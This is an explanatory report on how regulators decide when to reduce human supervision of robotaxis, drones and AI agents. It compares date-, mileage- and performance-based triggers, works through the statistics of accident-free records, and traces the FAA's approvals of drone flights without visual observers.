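# Calendar-based and performance-based rules for reducing human oversight of autonomous systems

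## What does it mean to withdraw oversight, and what can trigger it?

Autonomous systems carry out tasks without continuous human control. They include drones that fly planned routes, cars that drive themselves, and software agents, which are AI programs that complete multi-step tasks on a computer. Operators usually start these systems under close human supervision, then reduce that supervision in stages. For example, a robotaxi company takes the driver out of the car, a drone operator stops posting people along the route to watch the sky, or an office lets its software agent send routine emails that an employee used to approve.

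Each of these steps withdraws oversight, meaning that it leaves a machine with less human supervision. Fewer people may supervise the machine, they may be further away, or they may take part in its decisions less often. Withdrawal saves wages and lets a fleet grow faster than its staff. It also removes someone who might have caught a mistake, so regulators and companies need a way to decide when a step may happen. They have used dates, amounts of use and measured records of reliability, often in combination.

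### From a person on board to a check afterwards

The closest supervision comes from a person in or near the machine. In a self-driving car, this is the safety driver. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), defines a test driver as someone who sits in the driver's seat, monitors the road and the system, and can take over immediately. For a commercial drone, the supervisor is on the ground. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that under US rules dating from 2016, a pilot or a network of visual observers must keep the drone in sight for the whole flight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has granted the operator a waiver.

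A person who watches one machine remotely can still give it full attention, but has less sensory information. *Understanding teleoperation* (Nick, Damm and colleagues, 2025) lists what remote operators lack, including the feel of acceleration and of a sloping road, proper depth perception, sound, and video without delay. Watching several machines reduces oversight further because the person must divide their attention among them.

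In an even looser arrangement, a person does not watch at all and waits for a call. Nick and colleagues describe a hospital where robots carry medicines and laboratory samples between departments. When a robot meets an obstacle in a hallway, it sends an alert, and an operator looks through its front camera and chooses a way round. German law has created a similar role for cars, the "technical supervisor", who is responsible for compliance with traffic law but need not monitor the driving constantly. In the loosest arrangement, a person checks samples of finished work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes batch review among the ways of overseeing AI agents. A reviewer who finds a fault this way can correct the next run but cannot prevent the faulty one.

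The biggest change on this scale probably comes when a person stops watching the machine and instead waits for it to call. A watcher may notice trouble that the machine has missed, but a person on call depends on the machine to detect it. For example, a car that mistakes deep water for a wet road will not call for help.

Oversight also depends on how often the system must stop for approval. A software agent that needs approval before every action is under tight control, even though its supervisor only answers requests. Engineers call this supervisor "in the loop", and call someone who monitors and can step in "on the loop". *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories in which AI plans the experiments and robots run them, uses this idea to define six levels. At Level 0, people control everything and the AI advises. At Level 1, a person approves each step, and at Level 2, the system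 acts while a person watches continuously. At Level 3, it runs alone within strict limits with a person on standby, and at Level 4, people only check it periodically. Level 5, full independence, is included only as a theoretical endpoint.

### Remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote driving

People who supervise vehicles remotely do three different jobs, which public discussion often confuses. Remote monitoring means watching one or more vehicles to notice trouble. Remote assistance means giving advice or approval to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. Remote driving means steering, braking or accelerating the vehicle from a distance.

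SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) uses the example of a passing manoeuvre to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. A person who carries out the pass from a distance is driving remotely, while a person who sends instructions and lets the car make the pass on its own is providing remote assistance.

Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, offer a more technical test. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path, and then acts on the steering, throttle and brakes. Whatever equipment the operator uses, human input at the sensing or planning stage counts as assistance, and input that goes directly to the controls counts as driving. Suppose a car stops because it cannot tell a shadow from an obstacle, and the operator turns a steering wheel to show that she would drive straight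 over it. If the software uses this only as a hint about the object and then drives the car itself, her input counts as assistance.

Shi and colleagues treat monitoring as part of both remote driving and remote assistance, reasoning that a watcher needs to know what to look for. A remote driver must monitor the car all the time. A remote assistant may approve a manoeuvre and look away, as long as the car stays within the conditions it was designed for. The assistant must keep watching if they send the car into an area its software would have avoided, because the car may no longer be able to prevent a collision there.

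Definitions of remote assistance still differ over emergencies. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions". Shi and colleagues include deactivating a defective vehicle, and the California draft lets an assistant prompt a vehicle to bring itself to a safe stop. Two companies could therefore both report that their staff only assist, even though only one company's staff can halt a car.

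Robotaxi companies have mostly preferred remote assistance to remote driving. In *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, Hans and Walter (2025) write that Waymo and Zoox chose assistance apparently because it fits easily into existing driving software and demands less of the hardware and the network. Hans and Walter favour remote driving for roadworks and similar disruptions, where an assistant can help only after the vehicle has stopped. Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving, but assistance still requires a car that can nearly drive itself. Robotaxi companies have begun to disclose counts of their remote staff, but these mean little unless readers know whether the staff assist or drive.

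### Three triggers

A calendar trigger allows less supervision on a set date or after a set period, regardless of past performance. For example, California bars newly licensed teenagers from driving between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. during their first year unless a parent, an instructor or a licensed driver aged 25 or older supervises them, according to the California Highway Patrol's *Start Smart*. The restriction ends after that year.

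An exposure trigger allows less supervision after a set amount of use, such as miles, flights or cases handled. For example, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) describes a requirement that manufacturers complete 50,000 test miles with light vehicles, or 500,000 with heavy ones, at each phase of testing.

A performance trigger allows less supervision once measured results or a reviewed safety argument meet a stated standard. For example, the same California rules also require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

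Exposure and performance both come from operating the machine, but an exposure rule based on mileage counts use and need not judge results. If one company drives 50,000 miles without a collision and another drives the same distance with six, both meet a 50,000-mile requirement. The count also doesn't account for difficulty, so miles on an empty road at noon count as much as miles past a school in the rain. Exposure differs from calendar time too, because a car that sits in a garage for a year gets a year older without producing any evidence of how it drives. Use gives faults a chance to appear, but someone must then look for them and decide how many are too many. A rule that sets such a limit includes a performance trigger. *Safe-SDL* does this by requiring a run of incident-free operations, typically hundreds, before a laboratory moves from Level 2 to Level 3.

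Existing rules often combine triggers. The *California Driver's Handbook*, published by the California DMV, lists three conditions for drivers under 18. They must normally hold a learner's permit for six months (a calendar condition) and practise for at least 50 hours with an experienced driver, ten of them at night (an exposure condition), before taking the driving test (a performance condition). Triggers can also modify one another. The FAA's *Reliability Program Methods* (2018) covers how airlines may use operational data and performance standards to adjust the intervals between maintenance tasks, so past performance can change when maintenance is due.

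### Three uses of a date

A rule can contain dates that are not calendar triggers. The simplest way to tell whether a date is a calendar trigger is to ask what happens that day if nobody does anything.

A date is a calendar trigger only if supervision may be reduced when it arrives, without any further decision. Many start dates do not meet this definition, because they set when a rule takes effect but leave its tests in place. For example, the California DMV is phasing in parts of its 2026 rules on set dates, but no manufacturer may remove a safety driver merely because one of those dates has arrived.

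A legislature may require an agency to rule on an application, or to write a regulation, by a certain date. This deadline binds the agency but does not usually reduce oversight by itself. The agency can refuse approval, attach conditions or miss the deadline, and human supervision of the system continues in the meantime. If the law treats the agency's silence as approval, however, the deadline becomes a calendar trigger.

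An expiry date has the opposite effect to a scheduled withdrawal of oversight. If nobody acts, the permission lapses and the operator must stop or return to closer supervision. The California draft provides separate renewal applications for testing with a driver and for testing without one. Renewal gives the regulator a chance to review the record and requires the company to act if it wants to continue. Someone who objects to withdrawing oversight on a set date may therefore be content with permissions that expire on one.

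### The case for each trigger

A date is a practical trigger because a company can plan hiring and investment around it, an inspector can check it with no effort, and nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gives the economic reasoning behind this preference. Rules whose content the lawmaker settles in advance usually take more work to write, while open standards take more work for people to interpret and for officials to apply. People are also more likely to comply when they can easily work out what the law requires. But this argument favours any clear trigger, and a numerical limit on crashes per mile may be as clear as a date. The argument is mainly a reason to avoid tests such as "safe enough", which someone must interpret each time.

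The weakness of a calendar-based rule is that its date arrives regardless of the evidence. Barkin (2021), in *Challenges of Forward Guidance*, recounts how the US Federal Reserve announced in August 2011 that interest rates would probably stay low at least until mid-2013. Some of its policymakers worried that if the economy did not develop as forecast, the Fed would have to either carry out a plan that no longer made sense or revise the date, which would make people trust its later dates less. A regulator that has promised driverless operation by a given year faces the same choice if crash reports are worse than expected.

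In December 2012 the Fed switched from dates to conditions, including an unemployment rate above 6.5 percent. Barkin, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, prefers conditions in uncertain times but admits that they are not easy to use. One of them, that inflation expectations remain "well anchored", required judgment. A threshold can also prove as mistaken as a date if circumstances change, and traders and reporters kept asking for dates. The Fed did not produce the unemployment figure itself, whereas a company that wants to withdraw its supervisors often collects the data that will decide whether it can.

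That difference is the main weakness of performance triggers. The law professor Cary Coglianese describes the dangers in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. Volkswagen fraudulently evaded US emissions standards for seven years. Regulators first tested air bags on dummies the size of an average man, and bags that met the test exactly as written put children and smaller adults at added risk. Similarly, if a regulator judged robotaxis by how seldom they request human help, a company could improve its score by making its cars slower to request it. So someone has to choose a measure that is hard to manipulate, collect the data independently or audit them, and resist pressure for a favourable reading from a company with vehicles standing idle. Coglianese argues that the superiority of performance standards remains largely theoretical, not that they are worse than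 the alternatives.

An exposure trigger, such as a required number of miles driven, falls between a calendar trigger and a performance trigger. Miles are almost as easy to audit as dates, and an operator must run the system to accumulate them but can do so on easy roads.

Recent writing on AI clearly favours performance-based rules. *Safe-SDL* calls for "demonstrated competence criteria rather than arbitrary timelines", and Bengio and colleagues want the autonomy of AI agents to be "earned rather than granted by default". One advantage of a performance rule is that it can also restore oversight. In *Safe-SDL*, a safety incident automatically returns the laboratory to a lower level until people have found the cause and verified the correction, whereas a rule based only on a date has no way to reverse the change. But performance rules can be hard to apply. In *Generative AI for trustworthy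 systems* (2026), an interview study, a practitioner speaking about the energy industry expects to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system builds up. Confidence can grow simply because time has passed without a disaster, and a company that reduces oversight for that reason is following an unacknowledged calendar rule.

A performance trigger is worth the extra effort only if the regulator can learn something from the machine's record that a date does not provide. That record usually comes from a period when people were still supervising, so it reflects the errors they caught as well as the machine's ability. Regulators therefore need evidence on whether results gathered under supervision predict how the machine will behave without it well enough to act on.

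## How much trouble-free operation shows that a system is safe enough?

A system that has run without an accident may be safe, or it may not have run long enough to have one. Statistics can partly distinguish these cases by using the accident-free record to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. That limit depends on how much the system has operated, and it holds only while the system and its surroundings stay much the same.

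### The rule of three

Suppose that a system completes n independent trials, such as flights, deliveries or miles, and has the same unknown chance p of failing in each. The chance that it completes all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high rates. To find the highest rate that still fits the record reasonably well, statisticians set the chance of a clean run at 5 percent and solve for p:

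(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 100 cases without an error, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 3 percent. Even if a company drove California's minimum of 50,000 test miles for light vehicles without a crash, that would rule out only crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles.

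A system whose failure rate was at or above the bound would produce such a clean record at most 5 percent of the time. That is not the same as a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below the bound. A record with failures is still useful, but its bound is higher. The 3 becomes about 4.7 with one failure and about 6.3 with two.

### From 275 million miles to Waymo's record

In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million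 miles.

Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, a study would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. At the time, Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. Testing for more common outcomes takes far less driving. By the same method, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million miles without a crash would show that they match the rate of reported crashes.

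Robotaxi fleets have since grown far beyond the hundred cars in that example. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, whoever was at fault, and finds 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury. It also finds about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where human drivers would have had about 58, a 95 percent reduction that luck cannot plausibly explain.

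Waymo's 271 million miles don't settle how its cars compare with human drivers on deaths alone, although the total is close to RAND's 275 million. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just count as evidence that the cars were no worse. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo itself says it has too few miles to detect a difference in fatal crashes, which it counts together with serious-injury crashes.

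Dividing the record by city shows how quickly the evidence thins out. In Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, Waymo reports no crashes at all with serious injuries or deaths. The rule of three gives these upper bounds:

| Area | Driverless miles | Upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
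| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is clearly better than the human benchmark. The Austin record barely qualifies, and would fall short if the regulator required 97.5 percent confidence. In Atlanta, the cars could be worse than human drivers and still have had no serious crashes over the distance they drove.

The data have other limits. Analysts object that Waymo's cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). The cars also had remote assistance available during these miles, so the record supports running them without anyone at the wheel, but it does not show that the company could safely cut its remote staff.

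### Why elapsed time is weak evidence

A year of operation can include almost any amount of driving. Five vehicles that each cover 30,000 miles produce 150,000 miles in a year, while 500 such vehicles produce 15 million. If neither fleet has a serious crash, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the crash rate of one per 50,000 miles for the small fleet and one per 5 million for the large fleet. The large fleet's bound is close to Waymo's human benchmark for serious crashes, and the small fleet's is about a hundred times higher.

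A rule that required one year without a serious crash would also favour the operator with less evidence. Suppose that both fleets use identical cars that have a serious crash once per million miles, about five times the human rate. The small fleet would have an 86 percent chance of completing the year without one. The large fleet would average 15 crashes and have almost no chance of passing.

The same length of time can cover very different amounts of driving, even within one company. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) discussed its first million driverless miles, which included two collisions serious enough for a police report. By the company's later counts, its total rose from just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 271 million at the end of June, an average of a million miles in less than two days.

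### Repeated checking

The 5 percent error rate behind the rule of three applies to a test that a company takes once. Suppose a regulator lets the company retake the test every month until it passes, and a bad system has a 5 percent chance of passing each time. If the results are independent, the chance of failing twelve times in a row is 0.95¹², or about 54 percent. The bad system therefore has about a 46 percent chance of passing within a year and about a 71 percent chance within two years.

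A rule that requires an unbroken run of crash-free miles has the same flaw if the count restarts after every crash. Suppose the rule requires 3 million crash-free miles and a system crashes once per million miles on average. Each attempt has only a 5 percent chance of success, but the system will complete the required run after about 19 million miles on average. The fleet of 500 cars would drive that far in about 15 months, without the system becoming any safer.

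The simplest correction is to make each test harder. A regulator who plans twelve monthly tests and wants an overall error rate of 5 percent can allow a bad system only about a 0.4 percent chance of passing each one. The multiplier in the rule of three then rises from 3 to about 5.5, so each test needs nearly twice as many clean miles. This protects the public, but it also makes good systems fail more often. A system that crashed once per 5 million miles would fail even the original test of 3 million clean miles about 45 percent of the time.

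Sequential tests deal with both problems by keeping all the evidence in one running total. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the regulator chooses an unacceptable crash rate, say one per million miles, and a good one, say one per 5 million. The regulator then tracks how many times more probable the whole record is at the good rate than at the unacceptable one. Each million miles without a crash multiplies this ratio by about 2.2, and each crash divides it by 5.

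The company passes when the ratio reaches 20. A system that crashes at the unacceptable rate or higher has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that figure, however often anyone checks the ratio. With no crashes, the company passes after about 3.7 million miles instead of 3 million, and each crash adds about 2 million miles. The regulator can also set a lower limit, and end the test and refuse the company if the ratio falls that far.

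This guarantee covers one unchanged system. If the company alters its software between attempts, each version needs its own test, and repeated testing again raises the chance that a bad version passes. A company that submits twenty bad versions to a test with a 5 percent error rate should expect one to pass.

### What earlier evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined a much stricter requirement, that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For an assessor who starts with no useful knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failure.

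After 1,000 trouble-free hours, the system therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. It would need a billion trouble-free hours, or about 114,000 years of operation for a single machine, to have an even chance of lasting another billion.

A good development process cannot make up for too little operating evidence. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the estimated chance that the next system will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92 percent after ten successes out of ten. Littlewood and Strigini saw one solution in designing the wider system to rely less on the software. British nuclear guidance at the time did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which meant adding separate safety mechanisms. A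 human supervisor can serve as such a mechanism, which is a reason to keep one where the operating record cannot support a strong enough safety claim.

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to take account of earlier evidence without overstating it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete probability distribution for the failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that choosing one usually means adding assumptions that nobody can justify. Their method requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then uses whichever distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

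For example, suppose that design checks and earlier tests make an assessor 90 percent confident that a car is at least 100 times less deadly than human drivers. The least favourable distribution places that 90 percent at exactly 100 times better. It places the other 10 percent just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to expose. The odds that the car is safe enough then start at 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. The number of miles without a death is

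n = ln(19/9) ÷ (human death rate − target death rate) ≈ 69 million.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites the same figure. It is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, but the reduction comes entirely from the assessor's prior confidence. At 50 percent prior confidence, the requirement rises to about 273 million miles, and at 10 percent to about 476 million.

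The method's value therefore depends on whether anyone can justify such strong confidence before the car has driven much. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) warn that safety assessments made before operation can be badly wrong, and give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. In their 2022 paper, they recall that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket, despite expensive development and checking. An assessor who trusts the company's engineering too readily can remove most of the road test by assigning too high a confidence at the start.

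### Widening exposure in steps

Bishop and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a very low accident rate in advance. They suggest that a regulator instead ask whether the fleet will probably complete its next stretch of operation without causing an accident. Past operation supports confidence in a limited amount of future operation, which they call the confidence horizon. Each stretch completed safely adds to the fleet's record and so supports a longer next stretch.

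Suppose the assessor is 92 percent confident beforehand that the system has no dangerous fault, and wants 95 percent confidence that the next stretch of operation will be free of accidents. That stretch can then be five times as long as past operation. A very faulty system would probably have failed already, and a slightly faulty one will probably last a while longer, so even the worst case between them carries a limited risk. With less initial confidence, the next stretch must be shorter. At 82 percent it can be as long as past operation, and at 50 percent only a fifth as long.

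The size of the fleet determines how many months the horizon lasts. In one of their examples, five vehicles operate for 24 months, and those 120 vehicle-months support another 600 vehicle-months of operation. The same five vehicles would take ten years to use up the 600. If the operator begins adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use them up in about 10 months. If the operator instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon stays above 15 months throughout.

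The regulator can therefore use dates to schedule reviews without making them calendar triggers. It can calculate when the present evidence will no longer be sufficient and require a review before then, but it must recalculate the date if the operator expands faster than planned.

A single accident destroys all the confidence the method has built up, and the formula offers no way to rebuild it. The method also assumes substantial initial confidence that the system has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues consider that assumption plausible for simple machines in controlled places, such as a truck in a mine. For cars on public roads, they think the method suits only the early period of operation, and only between software updates.

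### What voids a record

All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini, who describes RAND's assumption as "invariance in a system and the way it is used". But autonomous systems often change, and so does the way they are used.

Most software updates are meant to improve a system, but a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where the next repair is as likely to do harm as good. Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware releases, because dividing them would leave too few for a useful comparison, and relies on a separate safety review to approve each new release. Its safety record over 271 million miles is therefore an average across many versions, although recent ones account for most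 of the driving. If the company can prove that an update did not make the system less safe, which is difficult, Bishop and colleagues would treat the old miles as if the new version had driven them.

A new place can matter as much as new software. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of Phoenix where Waymo operates, and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rates, 0.56 and 0.67, differ much less, which suggests that its performance carries over fairly well between such cities. The company still restores supervision after some changes. In July 2026, it announced that it would soon operate without anyone at the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, but its new Hyundai vehicles drove themselves with a specialist on board.

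Even a long record in the right place may not include rare conditions. The five areas in Waymo's data get no appreciable snow, so the data offer almost no evidence about driving in a Denver winter. A record may also include few unusual events, even on familiar streets. If cars meet a certain hazard once per 10 million miles, Waymo's fleet in Austin has met it about twice. Handling it safely both times would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 78 percent.

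The most serious gap in a trouble-free record, when it is used to justify withdrawing oversight, is that it omits the failures a supervisor prevented. Suppose a car would crash once per 100,000 miles on its own, and its safety driver prevents 19 of every 20 crashes. With the driver, the car will average one crash per 2 million miles and have a 61 percent chance of completing a million miles without any. If the company then removes the driver, it should expect ten crashes over the next million miles.

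To correct for this, an analyst has to judge what would have happened without each intervention. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of an automatic safety monitor that can override a car's plans. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. The analyst has to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on how the simulation models other road users. The same problem arises when a person brakes.

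Salako and Muhammad find that logs which do not separate false alarms from missed hazards can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the analyst tries to use them cautiously.

Interventions need to be examined as well as counted. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements (occasions when a human driver took over) and found that such models could help a company plan its testing. But in the follow-up study, Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend. Disengagements can become rarer because the software has improved, but also because the routes are easier or the safety drivers have grown more trusting.

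### Near misses and simulation

Regulators may not need to wait for crashes, because near misses happen more often and so provide evidence sooner. Engineers can also simulate more dangerous situations in a day than a fleet would meet in years. Kalra and Paddock also recommended simulation and other forms of testing to supplement road miles. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a way to combine tests, field data and near misses by estimating the chance of failure separately for each type of situation, so that thousands of easy miles don't hide a weakness at, say, unlit crossings.

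Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to establish their rate of fatal crashes, but simulation can provide some evidence. The company reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar kinds of fatal crash, but not about new kinds that only an automated car would cause, because the sample contains only crashes that people had.

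Near misses help to predict accidents only if the ratio between the two is known and stable, and a ratio learned from human drivers may not apply to software. A car that keeps a generous distance from other vehicles but cannot recognise an overturned truck might have very few near misses before a fatal crash. Bishop and colleagues regard the link between such early indicators and actual accidents as a major open concern.

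Simulated tests also need rules as strict as those for real ones. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) calls for a sounder basis for deciding when to stop testing and for judging how much risk remains and how accurately a simulator represents the road. Without such rules, a company can keep running scenarios until the results look good, which is a form of repeated checking.

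In the Bayesian calculation, good simulation results raise the assessor's initial confidence, which reduces the number of road miles required. If the simulator were wrong, the road test would then be too short to reveal the error. One safeguard is to keep comparing the predictions with what happens on the road. Waymo says it decides whether to release a system based on its safety case, then uses the later crash data to check whether that process can be trusted. Such a check works best when the company expands slowly enough to see the results before the next step.

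## How did US drone operators get permission to fly without visual observers?

A visual observer stands on the ground, watches a drone and the sky around it, and warns the pilot when another aircraft approaches. One observer may be enough on a building site, but a 14-mile delivery route needs a chain of them, and their wages can cancel the savings from using a drone. Operators have therefore pressed the FAA for years to let them fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) without observers along the route. The FAA has given permission case by case, usually based on the operator's plan and equipment rather than its flight record.

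### From exemptions to Part 107

Until 2016, the United States had no general rule for small commercial drones. In 2014, the FAA began to grant companies individual exemptions under Section 333 of a 2012 aviation law (FAA, *Drone Normalization Strategy Report*, 2026). That year, the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had worked with industry for many years without reaching consensus on standards for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, or for reliable data links between drones and their ground stations (DOT OIG, 2014).

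The FAA also had little information about the flights it had allowed, so although it could judge an applicant's plan, it could not easily learn from what happened afterwards. Its field offices were responsible for overseeing drone operators, but according to DOT OIG (2016), headquarters did not tell them enough about where or when most of the drones would fly. Meanwhile, reports of drone sightings, mostly from pilots, had risen to more than 100 a month.

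In June 2016, the FAA published Part 107, a general rule for drones weighing less than 55 pounds. Its line-of-sight requirement means the operator must know the drone's location, altitude and direction of flight and watch the airspace for traffic and other hazards, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The drone must give way to all other aircraft.

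Part 107 did not allow flights out of sight or over people, both of which the industry valued highly, according to a 2018 DOT OIG audit. But the FAA could waive the line-of-sight requirement for an operator if it found that the proposed flights would be safe under the terms of the waiver. That test does not include hours flown or a past accident rate, so a company with a good plan and very little flying experience could in principle pass it.

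### What replaces an observer's eyes

An applicant for a BVLOS waiver must explain how it will detect and avoid other aircraft. Satellite positioning and a radio link can show a pilot where the drone is. The observer's other task, noticing an unexpected helicopter or crop duster, is harder to replace. Such aircraft often fly below 500 feet, in the same airspace as small drones.

Most waivers rely on ADS-B. Many crewed aircraft carry a transmitter that broadcasts their GPS position, altitude and speed at least once a second. A drone operator can pick up these broadcasts with a receiver on the drone or on the ground, which is known as ADS-B In. One operator told GAO that its drones detect such aircraft a few miles away, early enough to change course. Another has an operations centre where staff monitor nearby traffic remotely and direct the drones away from it. Some drones also carry software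 that steers them away from traffic automatically.

ADS-B In's main weakness is that it detects only aircraft that are broadcasting. Gliders, balloons, and some crop dusters and helicopters do not have to carry a transmitter, and the FAA lets some aircraft on sensitive government missions switch theirs off. An observer might see any of these. Pilots of crewed aircraft cannot count on ADS-B to reveal the drone either, because the FAA generally bars small drones from transmitting. One reason for the ban is that large numbers of drones could saturate the frequencies that crewed aircraft use.

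Other equipment can detect aircraft that do not broadcast. Cameras on the drone or on a tripod can cover the whole surrounding sky, and an avionics manufacturer told GAO that they can be better than an observer at finding hard-to-see aircraft. Acoustic systems pick up sounds with sensitive microphones and compare them with a library of engine and propeller sounds. They also give the aircraft's rough direction, and they work best in quiet, remote places. Ground radar detects the reflections of radio signals it sends out, so the operator can follow traffic on a screen.

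Private pilots' groups told GAO that the safest choice at present would be ADS-B In combined with one of these systems. Drone companies generally considered ADS-B In the most effective technology for detecting aircraft that broadcast, and some interviewees warned that additional equipment adds weight, which can itself affect safety. GAO interviewed only about two dozen organisations, so its report cannot show how common each view is. But the pilots' groups are right that an ADS-B receiver, unlike an observer, cannot detect aircraft that do not broadcast. The safety of flights under a waiver that relies on ADS-B In alone therefore depends on how many of those aircraft fly in the area.

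An operator can also avoid most of the problem of detecting other aircraft by flying where they almost never go. In a "shielded" operation, the drone stays close to a structure or the ground. *Breaking Regulatory Barriers*, by the US drone maker Skydio, describes approvals for flights at or below 50 feet above the ground. Pilots have good reason to avoid a power station's chimney, so a drone inspecting one is unlikely to meet an aircraft. The argument is weaker over farmland, where crop dusters may fly very low.

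### The first approvals without observers

In October 2017, a presidential memorandum created the Integration Pilot Program, in which state, local and tribal governments worked with drone companies on more complex flights. The programme had nine lead participants and ended in October 2020. DOT OIG (2022) found that it had made progress but had not fully met the expectations of industry and participants. Poor planning, problems with data requirements, and the way the FAA divided the work among its offices had held it back. DOT OIG could not say when BVLOS flights would become economically viable across the country.

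The FAA launched a successor, BEYOND, the day after the pilot programme ended, and eight of the nine participants continued. According to the news site HSToday, BEYOND aimed to make BVLOS operations "repeatable, scalable, and economically viable". The FAA's *BEYOND* page adds that the programme would work towards flights under established rules rather than waivers, and collect data for performance-based standards.

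The best-known early approval came outside these programmes, on 14 January 2021, when the FAA allowed American Robotics, a Massachusetts company, to fly automated drones with no one on site. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2021), which advised the company, calls this the first such approval and says earlier ones required observers along the flight path or other restrictions, such as keeping the drone close to infrastructure. Some operators may therefore have flown without observers before 2021, but only near structures.

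The FAA approved American Robotics' flights under narrow conditions. The drones weighed less than 20 pounds and used acoustic sensors to detect aircraft. *FAA Approves Fully Automated Commercial Drone Flights* (Paul, 2021) describes preset routes, advance notice to other pilots of the location and altitude, and permission that ran until the end of January 2023. The company could fly only in rural areas, in daylight and below 400 feet (The Next Web, *US regulator approves first-ever fully autonomous commercial drone flights*, 2021). Few aircraft fly in such places, so the restrictions limited the harm if the sensors failed to detect one.

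BEYOND participants and their partners obtained similar approvals over the next three years. The FAA page is the source for the approvals below, except for the detail that Dominion Energy needed neither an observer nor detection equipment, which comes from Skydio.

| Approval | Operator and area | What replaced the observer |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2022 | Iris Automation, unpopulated land south of Reno | Detection system on the drone |
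| About April 2022 | Iris Automation, a fixed area | Detection system on the ground |
| April 2022 | Dominion Energy, more than 40 power facilities in seven states | Flight close to structures |
| January 2023 | Choctaw Nation, Oklahoma | Ground radar and ADS-B In on one display |
| February 2024 | Choctaw Nation, inspections on its ranch | Flight close to structures |

Iris Automation relied solely on its onboard system to identify and avoid other aircraft. The Choctaw Nation's first approval combined two kinds of detection, and by October 2023 the Nation had flown round trips of more than 28 miles without observers. Its ranch approval replaced an earlier waiver that had allowed flights beyond visual line of sight there only with an observer.

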